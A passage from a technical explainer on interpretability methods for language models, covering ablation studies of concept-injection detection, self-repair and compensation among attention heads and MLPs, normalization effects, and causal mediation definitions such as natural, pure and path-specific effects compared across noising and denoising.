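Macar and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They replaced the output of one MLP layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection of injections from 39.0% to 24.2%. The model never reported an injection when there was none, so M is 1 − 24.2/39.0 = 0.38. Doing the same to whole attention layers, one at a time, made little difference.

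They then tested individual features within layers, using transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with more interpretable features. They selected the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly toward "No". Many of these features are active by default, and an injection suppresses them. Holding the top-ranked ones at their no-injection values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, which gives an M of 0.74. As a control, they ablated the 200 features that pushed most strongly toward "Yes", which had no meaningful effect.

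The researchers also forced the model to name a concept by starting its reply with a claim to have detected one. Holding the "No" features at their no-injection values lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model kept most of its ability to name the concept when most detection was gone. This counts against the idea that "yes" is simply a by-product of a tendency to mention the concept, but doesn't refute it, because the "No" features could be an intermediate step between that tendency and the answer.

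Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, studied attention heads instead. Their prompt lists ten labeled words. They inject a concept at one of them, and the model has to give that word's label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no earlier answer text to read, which satisfies internality. Because they inject at a single earlier word, only attention can carry the information to the end of the prompt.

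They found two groups of heads. The 32 gate heads, in the middle layers, mainly affect whether the model reports any position. One or two router heads in a later layer mainly affect which position it reports. In injected runs, Zou and colleagues set the gate heads, the router heads or both to their values from a run without an injection. Their rates of "none" answers give the following mediated fractions for the injection's effect on whether the model reports a position:

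| Model | "None" without injection | "None" with injection | M, gate heads | M, router heads | M, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.4% | 37.7% | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 25.3% | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 23.8% | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

In every model, the separate shares add up to more than 1 and to more than the joint share. The overlap is the same as in the small network. Gate heads come before router heads, so some of the injection's influence passes through both and is counted in both shares.

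These fractions are imprecise because the rates without an injection come from only 180 prompts per model. For Llama, the interval for that rate runs from 55.5% to 69.5%, and that uncertainty alone would put the gate heads' share anywhere between 0.80 and 1.17.

Controls are especially important here because Zou and colleagues found the gate heads by searching for the set that best suppressed position reports. They tested the chosen set on new words and concepts. They also used validation data to compare it with ten random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. The chosen heads had a larger effect in all three models.

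Attention heads matter a lot here, although Macar and colleagues found little effect from attention layers. The two studies used different tasks and models, and they also intervened on different numbers of components at once. Zou and colleagues froze 32 heads spread over several layers. Macar and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time, which could easily miss a route made up of many weak parts.

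### What the reports track

Zou and colleagues also tested whether information about the position is enough to produce a report. They froze the gate heads at their no-injection values and set the router heads' outputs to those from an injected run. Qwen still answered "none" 76.3% of the time, about twice as often as in ordinary injected runs. They take this as evidence that Qwen does not translate the injection directly into a label, and so as indirect support for the metacognitive criterion.

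But a second stage of processing can respond to the model's state without representing it as a state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nobody would call the rule introspective.

Singh and colleagues also ran trials in which they injected nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both detected real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model reliably told the two cases apart. The injected state causes the report in a real injection trial, but the report may only mean that something is unusual.

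Zou and colleagues' results do not fit the simplest version of that explanation, in which a detector responds to any large disturbance. When they injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, Qwen reported a position in 3.4% of trials, and in 3.3% when they injected nothing. The models also rarely picked out a listed word when it was replaced with the concept's name and nothing was injected. However, Zou and colleagues used smaller models and had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. Their models may therefore be selective for those concepts without being able to tell an injection from a strange prompt.

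## Reading a small total effect: components that compensate

The Name Mover Heads have the largest positive direct effects on GPT-2 small's answer in the indirect object task. Yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the same experiment lowered it by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Judged by these total effects alone, the heads would seem to barely matter.

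The Backup Name Mover Heads compensate for most of the loss. Wang and colleagues found that these eight heads behave in different ways when nothing is ablated. Four behave much like Name Mover Heads. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, which raises both logits and changes the difference between them little. One mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subject of the clause.

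*Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the heads that looked most like backups while ablating the Name Mover Heads. The logit difference fell sharply, so the frozen heads cause much of the recovery.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes activations and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. They also wondered whether anything similar happens in other tasks.

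### Whole layers in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention and MLP layer, they compared the layer's direct effect, calculated by direct logit attribution, with the total effect of ablating it.

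For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes what it adds directly to the logit and may also remove information that later layers use. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers, which have few components after them that could respond to the ablation.

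To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Several of the late MLP layers that suppress the leading token also suppressed it less after the ablation.

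The compensatory effect is the sum of these changes in direct effect. If an ablated layer used to add 2 to the logit and the later layers together add 1.4 more than before, the logit falls by only 0.6 and the compensation is 70%. McGrath and colleagues found roughly this percentage in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. On average, compensation was incomplete for every attention layer after layer 13.

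At layer 23, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance between prompts in how the later layers responded. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not its size. Almost all of the response came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less. Attention layers contributed more when earlier layers were ablated. So the compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where hardly any of it consisted of one component replacing another's function.

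The model's developers trained it without dropout, so compensation doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues use two small functions to show how a total effect can vanish. Let the output be y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x equals u in the clean run. The erasure function is f = −x. The self-repair function is 0 as long as x = u, and u otherwise. With u = 4, they give:

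| | Erasure: f | Erasure: y | Self-repair: f | Self-repair: y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean run, x = 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x ablated to 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| x ablated to 0, f frozen | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| x halved to 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

For both functions, the total effect of ablating x is 0 and the direct effect is −4. Together, these numbers show that something compensates, but not whether it does so by erasure or self-repair. Under erasure, f removes whatever x contributes, so x adds nothing to the output even in the clean run. Under self-repair, x supplies the whole output, and f would supply it if x did not.

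Two other measurements tell the functions apart. One is the value of f in the clean run, which is −4 under erasure and 0 under self-repair. The other is how f responds to a partial ablation. If x drops to 2, the erasure function's output shrinks in proportion, while the self-repair function switches on fully and adds back more than the ablation removed.

Component C in the small network performs a weaker form of erasure, since it subtracts only half of what it reads. Later papers use "self-repair" more loosely, for any response that offsets the effect of an ablation.

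### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether compensation also occurs when a researcher ablates only one head, on text that nobody has selected for a task. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect,

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose resampling removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a head that had supported the right token means that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

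Researchers ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data and repeated the experiment on other models. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete.

Two heads in Pythia-410M looked well repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied enormously from one token to the next. On some tokens, ablation raised the logit of the correct token. For one head with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the change in the logit at all. Ablating single heads did not give cleaner results than ablating whole layers, though Rushing and Nanda had hoped it would. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

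Part of the variation comes from the neurons involved. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often contributed much of the repair. In Llama-7B, this layer has 11,008 neurons, and in more than 40% of cases the most helpful one offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Most of these neurons had a negative effect on the correct token in the clean run and a weaker negative effect after the ablation, as in the erasure function. The neurons that help most differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

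Rushing and Nanda think that incomplete self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even if compensation hides half of their effect. This is a reasonable rule for ordinary text, but the Name Mover Heads are an exception. On a narrow task, compensation can be nearly complete for the heads that matter most.

### Normalization as a mediator

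In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for these heads too. When one of them is ablated, only the scale factor of the final normalization can change in response.

Write S for this factor in the clean run and S′ for its value after the ablation. If no head or MLP reacts, then

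change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the direct effect lowers the logit to 9.5, and the rescaling raises it to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31. A researcher who freezes every other head and MLP but lets the scale change will measure 0.31, while one who also freezes the scale will measure 0.5. Both are direct effects of the head, measured with different variables held fixed.

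Rearranging the equation shows that normalization restores

(S/S′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect),

which here is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19. This amount depends mainly on how strongly the rest of the network supports the token. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the same rescaling would have restored 0.198, and ablating the head would have raised the logit. So some of the cases in which compensation exceeds the loss may not involve any component taking over.

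The choice of outcome also matters. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect object task is 3.56, and a ratio of 1.02 adds at most about 0.07.

S/S′ tends to be greater than 1 because the outputs of different components often point in similar directions. Removing one output shortens the residual stream, and replacing it with a value from an unrelated text doesn't restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They recommend either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation.

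They roughly estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over tokens and over many layers. The restored share can be huge on tokens where the direct effect is tiny, so they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging. As they point out, an average of 30% could then also mean that normalization restores more than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although their introduction describes it as a share of the self-repair.

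### Accounting for the whole response

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the compensation on the indirect object task into parts that add up exactly:

H = D − R − B − N.

Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL. The logit difference fell by 0.97 logits less than the direct effect that the ablation removed, because the rest of the network compensated. Changes in heads that normally oppose the answer, like the Negative Name Mover Heads, restored 0.32 logits, changes in all other heads and MLP layers restored 0.51, and the final normalization restored about 0.14.

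These parts add up by definition, so the split alone doesn't show what would happen if a component could not respond. To find out, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation in the Pythia models while freezing the responding heads at their clean-run outputs.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall, nothing frozen | Fall, backups frozen | Fall, backups and opposing heads frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
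| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In Pythia-410M, the ablation slightly improved the answer, and freezing the backups alone changed little. Freezing the opposing heads as well revealed almost the entire loss. In the clean run, those heads subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so a drop in their opposition can offset a much larger loss in the smaller model. A total effect near zero is therefore more likely to mislead in the smaller model, at least on this task.

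The result for Pythia-12B is harder to interpret. After the ablation, the changes in the direct effects of all the remaining heads, apart from the opposing ones, added up to 0.07 logits. Yet freezing the selected backups made the fall about 0.30 logits larger. The backups may reduce the fall substantially while other heads increase it, so that their changes mostly cancel. Freezing the backups also alters what later components receive. Gupta and colleagues have not tested how much of the discrepancy each of these explains.

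### Ablation as a dose

Halving x distinguished erasure from self-repair in the table of functions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted.

In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. Giving the core the values it has on the partner statement lowered the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%. They then varied the core's activation continuously. If the core has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, a dose of λ sets it to

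m − (λ/2)(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the core at its clean value a. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint m, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value a′. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

The head that writes 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John" shows what this means for the usual methods:

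| Replacement | Dose on "Mary" prompts | Dose on "John" prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 |
| mean (10) | 0 | 0 |
| value from a prompt with the other answer | −1 | −1 |
| zero | −10 | 10 |

Zero ablation multiplies the signal by ten on both "Mary" and "John" prompts but reverses it only on "Mary" prompts, so the network in that example answered "John" every time.

Mean ablation is less reliable in real models than in the example. The formula divides by a′ − a, so a pair with similar activations gets a large dose even if the mean is close to the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation in GPT-2 small and found that the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

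### A straight line for each later direction

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later parts of the model respond to the dose. Their unit is a direction, which may be a neuron or a single channel of an attention head. With the core at dose λ, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirrored dose. The direction's contribution, E, is how much this replacement lowers the preference for the right verdict. The direction supports the right verdict if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative.

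They found that

E = own + γλ

holds approximately for doses between −1 and 1. "Own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. They call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

For one neuron in the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B, own is about −1.78 and γ about −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −1.78 − 1.16 = −2.94 in the clean run and −1.78 when the dose is 0. The neuron opposes the right verdict in both cases, but less when the core's signal is missing, and an ablation study would count that reduction as compensation. The neuron supports the right verdict only at doses below −1.

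Of 81 directions downstream of a core, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues say that these 68 follow the law, but their test checks only that the slope is not zero. The evidence that the response is linear comes from a separate check, in which they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted E at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a direction's range.

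This required separate values of own for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error on the new doses. So the response bends a little but is smooth and close to a straight line. A backup that stayed off until the signal was gone, like the self-repair function, would have produced a step.

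Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They included several Backup Name Mover Heads, but Negative Name Mover Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89.

The other Negative Name Mover Head, 11.10, had a curved response. It depended on the core largely through 10.7, which was free to react. When Ahmad and colleagues set 10.7 to its swapped value together with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight, and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. The reaction of 10.7 had masked most of the dependence of 11.10 on the core.

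### Standing opposition or proportional backup

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is present before any ablation. On their account, counterweights always oppose the core's signal, and an ablation releases that opposition by removing the signal. Two further results suggest that γ is a property of the trained network rather than of the experiment. The same directions respond in versions of the models without instruction tuning, and the weights alone partly predict which directions have large slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), though not whether the slopes are positive or negative.

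The account fits the Qwen neuron well. But a direction with a negative γ doesn't necessarily oppose the right verdict in the clean run, because its contribution there is own + γ. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. Most people would call this neuron a backup, because it contributes about 0.002 in the clean run but 0.095 when the core carries no signal.

We can describe this neuron as making a steady contribution that the core's signal normally cancels, or as a backup that grows in proportion to what is missing. Both descriptions predict the same straight line, so measurements at different doses cannot decide between them. The experiments are evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly, but they don't show that all compensation comes from removing a signal that was cancelling a steady contribution.

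Rushing and Nanda had already suggested something close to a proportional backup, in which later layers may correct the errors that remain in the residual stream's provisional answer. A head that could move a name would then do so only to the extent that no earlier head had. They observed Backup Name Mover Heads moving names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. These heads also moved names in the indirect object task when they received the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read. They call the idea speculative and mention evidence against it, such as their impression that other heads do not compensate for induction heads.

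### Two figures for normalization

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the response they measured. This figure and Rushing and Nanda's 30% are shares of different quantities, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much rescaling changes the whole logit of the correct token, as a share of the ablated head's direct effect. In the example with a ratio of 1.02, that share is 0.19/0.5, or 38%. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much rescaling changes the contribution of one later direction, as a share of the total change in that contribution. A counterweight in Gemma contributed −1.42 on true statements, and this rose by 1.89 when the core took its partner's value. A ratio of 1.02 would instead have lowered it by only 0.03. Several counterweights also switched from opposition to support, which rescaling can't cause.

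The interventions also differ. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, but replacing a neuron's value with one from a partner statement doesn't necessarily do so. In three of the models, this replacement gave scale ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters when a researcher deletes a component and recommend freezing the scale in that case, so their 4.5% figure doesn't justify leaving it free in an ordinary ablation. Normalization also restores part of the logit whether or not any counterweight exists, which conflicts with their claim that self-repair has a single explanation.

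### Limits of the dose account

The four larger models performed only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues read the verdict from a single token. They selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsehood. It is unknown whether compensation is as regular in other directions or in longer answers. The test on GPT-2 small used a different task and heads chosen by other researchers, but only ten of them. The fits also depended heavily on the clean run. Without it, two of the heads no longer passed the test, and a head that the core cannot affect began to pass.

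The limited range of doses is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to reinterpret older ablations. Beyond a dose of −1, most directions respond less than the line predicts. Zero ablation can fall far outside the range, as it did with the head that writes 9 or 11, and mean ablation falls outside it on some prompts. The formula still gives the dose for such an ablation, but the law does not predict how much the network will compensate at that dose.

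## Choosing the run that supplies the held values

Most of the experiments so far overwrote a component in the clean run, which is called noising. The reverse, called denoising, restores a component to its clean value in the corrupted run, as in the factual recall experiment with "The Eiffel Tower". The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. One network outputs the larger of the two, Y = max(A, B), so its output is 1 if either component is 1. Another network outputs the smaller, Y = min(A, B), so its output is 1 only if both components are 1.

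| | Y = max(A, B) | Y = min(A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated in the clean run (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| **Effect of ablating A** | **0** | **1** |
| Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A restored in the corrupted run (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| **Effect of restoring A** | **1** | **0** |

In the max network, ablating A doesn't change the output because B is still 1, but restoring A has the full effect because B is 0. In the min network, ablating A has the full effect and restoring it has none. The same results hold for B, so someone who only ablates would conclude that neither component of the max network matters, although together they determine its whole output. Someone who only restores would conclude the same about the min network.

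The choice of run also matters for frozen components. A has a direct effect of 0 on max(A, B) if a researcher freezes B at its clean value, and 1 if they freeze B at its corrupted value.

### Chosen values and natural values

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before researchers began ablating transformers. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, looked for ways to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also work for nonlinear equations.

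Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Let X be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not, let Z be the dose of aspirin, and let Y be the patient's recovery. Y(x, z) is the recovery when an experimenter sets X to x and Z to z, and Z(x) is the dose the patient would choose under treatment x.

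| Effect of the drug | Formula | Aspirin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | responds to the drug |
| Controlled direct | Y(1, z) − Y(0, z) | stays at a dose z that the experimenter picks |
| Natural direct | Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | stays at the dose the patient takes without the drug |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | changes as if the patient had the drug, which the experimenter withholds |

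A variable has a controlled direct effect, in Pearl's qualitative sense, if the difference is nonzero for at least one z. This is essentially Woodward's condition for a direct cause. There is no controlled *indirect* effect, because holding Z fixed blocks the path through Z, and the direct path has no variable to hold fixed.

Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The total effect of the drug is 1, because the patient recovers with it and not without it. The controlled direct effect is 1 if the experimenter supplies aspirin and 0 if the experimenter withholds it. The natural direct effect is 0, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. The natural indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin alone does nothing. Both natural effects are therefore 0 even though the drug cures the patient. The example has the same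 structure as the min network, with the drug and the aspirin as the two components.

Pearl showed that the total effect of a change equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the *reverse* change. If the patient stops the drug but keeps taking aspirin, recovery falls from 1 to 0, so the reverse change has a natural direct effect of −1. The natural indirect effect of the original change is 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effects, so the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects of the same change.

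The patient's equations are Z = X and Y = XZ. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) uses the same equations for smoking, blood pressure and heart disease. If an analyst subtracts the natural direct effect from the total effect and calls the remainder indirect, the harm from taking up smoking is entirely indirect, through blood pressure, but the benefit of quitting is entirely direct. Kawakami and Tian find this paradoxical and propose dividing the change in smoking into tiny steps and adding up the direct and indirect effects of each step. For these equations, their method assigns half of the total effect to each path. The method is harder to apply to a language model because there are no prompts halfway between two sentences. A researcher would have to interpolate between activations, and there may be no input that produces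 the interpolated values.

### Holding a value along some paths only

Pearl's most general notion is the *path-specific effect*, in which a variable sends its new value along some arrows and its old value along others. To isolate the path from A through B and then C in the small network from the beginning, we give B the new A, give C the new B but the old A, and give Y the new C but the old A and B. When A drops from 1 to 0, B becomes 0, C becomes −0.5(1 + 0) = −0.5 and Y becomes 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5. Y rises by 1.5, which matches this path's contribution of −1.5 to the fall of 2.

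The natural direct effect is the special case that uses only the arrow from X to Y, and the natural indirect effect is the one that uses every other arrow. With more mediators, each effect has more possible versions, because each blocked arrow can carry a value from either condition. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* lists eight versions of the indirect effect through only the first of two mediators.

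Many of these quantities cannot be measured in patients. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions if the experimenter randomizes only the treatment. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved that no set of experiments can determine an effect in which one variable passes on its new value along one path and its old value along another. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics. Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia would then have to affect survival as it does with AZT but affect antibiotic use as it does without AZT.

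Every transformer component is in a similar position, because the residual stream lets information from earlier layers reach later ones both through the component and around it. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same sentence under any intervention, and path patching already feeds different versions of one variable to different receivers, so the natural and path-specific effects can all be computed. The difficulty for networks is that these effects differ from one another.

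### From patients to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which they describe as a first attempt of its kind. They studied gender bias, with the prompt as the treatment and a neuron or attention head as the mediator. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

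To measure the natural direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". To measure the natural indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value for "man".

Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on longer sentences with a changed pronoun. The sum of the heads' separate indirect effects differed from the effect of intervening on all heads at once by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, and the researchers show that this requires the prompt and the mediator not to interact.

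In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, while intervening on all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. Part of the gap may arise because effects are measured as proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities, and effects that add in the logits multiply in that ratio. Two neurons that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1 and 1, but together they quadruple it, an effect of 3. On a single prompt, many small effects that sum to 4.0 could compound to about e⁴ − 1, or 54, even if they only added in the logits.

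### One name for several quantities

Anyone comparing papers has to check what each means by an indirect effect. Robins and Greenland's name for Pearl's natural indirect effect is the *pure indirect effect*. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele keeps that name and uses "natural indirect effect" for

Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0)),

in which the patient gets the drug both times and only the aspirin changes. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, define it this way too. For the patient who needs both drug and aspirin, the natural indirect effect is 0 by Pearl's definition and 1 by VanderWeele's.

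Interpretability researchers usually run the model on the original input and replace a component's value with its value from another input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this replacement to define a component's indirect effect. The definition matches either Pearl's or VanderWeele's, depending on which input we call the treatment.

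McGrath and colleagues' indirect effect also has a different cause and different mediators. As in their formula for the direct effect, the cause is the component, and the mediators are the other parts of the network. Their indirect effect is the part of an ablation's effect that travels through those other parts. Vig and colleagues measure the part of a prompt's effect that travels through the component itself. In the small network, the whole effect of the input x passes through A, so the indirect effect of x through A is 2. The indirect effect of A through B and C is 1.

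### The difference between noising and denoising

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use VanderWeele's names, with the clean input a as the treatment and the corrupted input a′ as the baseline. M(a) and M(a′) are a component's outputs on the two inputs, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the network's output on the clean input with the component's corrupted value inserted. Noising measures the natural indirect effect,

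NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

and denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

They call the difference between the two the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

so that NIE = PIE + INT. For A in the max network, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the effect of ablation is 1 − 1 = 0. For the min network, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the effect of ablation is 0 + 1 = 1. INT is negative when the component matters less in the clean run than in the corrupted run, and positive when it matters more.

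The total effect of changing the input also includes a *pure direct effect*, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which is the change in output when the input changes but the component keeps its corrupted value. The three parts sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for max and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for min, where the entire effect is interaction.

Denoising measures the difference a component makes when everything else starts from the corrupted input, and noising measures the difference it makes when everything else starts from the clean one. If the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are swapped, PIE and NIE trade places, with their signs reversed, and INT stays the same. Neither PIE nor NIE is therefore a more correct measure of the component's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the interaction as inflating or deflating the result of an ablation, which wrongly suggests that denoising measures the component's true contribution.

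### When the two tests agree

A component's bypass is everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes. For an attention head, this means the stream that enters the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of INT is at most the product of three quantities:

- how far the component's output moves when the input changes from corrupted to clean;
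- how far the bypass moves;
- how sharply the later computation curves, at its most curved point between the four runs.

With Y = A × B, which equals min(A, B) when both are 0 or 1, each distance is 1 and the curvature is 1. The limit is therefore 1, which is exactly the interaction. If the component or the bypass doesn't move, INT is 0. It is also 0 if the later computation simply adds the effects of the two, as a linear one does. (The functions max and min have a sharp corner, so the limit does not apply to them, but the formula for INT does.)

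The limit implies that noising and denoising should agree more closely when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by NIE and by PIE, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical.

| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | one word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
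| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | one word | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | the start year replaced with one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | the start year replaced with one ending in 01 | 0.10 |

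The pattern fits the prediction only roughly, because the gender bias prompts also differ by a single word. A small change in wording can apparently produce a large change in activations, or one that the later layers respond to very nonlinearly.

On the indirect object task, the two tests disagree even about the important heads. A low correlation alone would not show this, because these correlations count every head equally, and tiny interactions can reorder the many heads that hardly affect the task.

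The same limit may explain why Vig and colleagues saw so little interaction among attention heads. They changed only "she" to "he" in those sentences, so neither the heads' outputs nor the rest of the stream changed much.

It also explains why the problem doesn't arise in some benchmarks. Researchers often test interpretability methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, because they know what every component in these models does. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and an operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of different components usually just add up. Of 129 such models, 99 had essentially no interaction at any component. A method that ranks components perfectly in these models may still fail in a trained model.

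### Which heads each ranking misses

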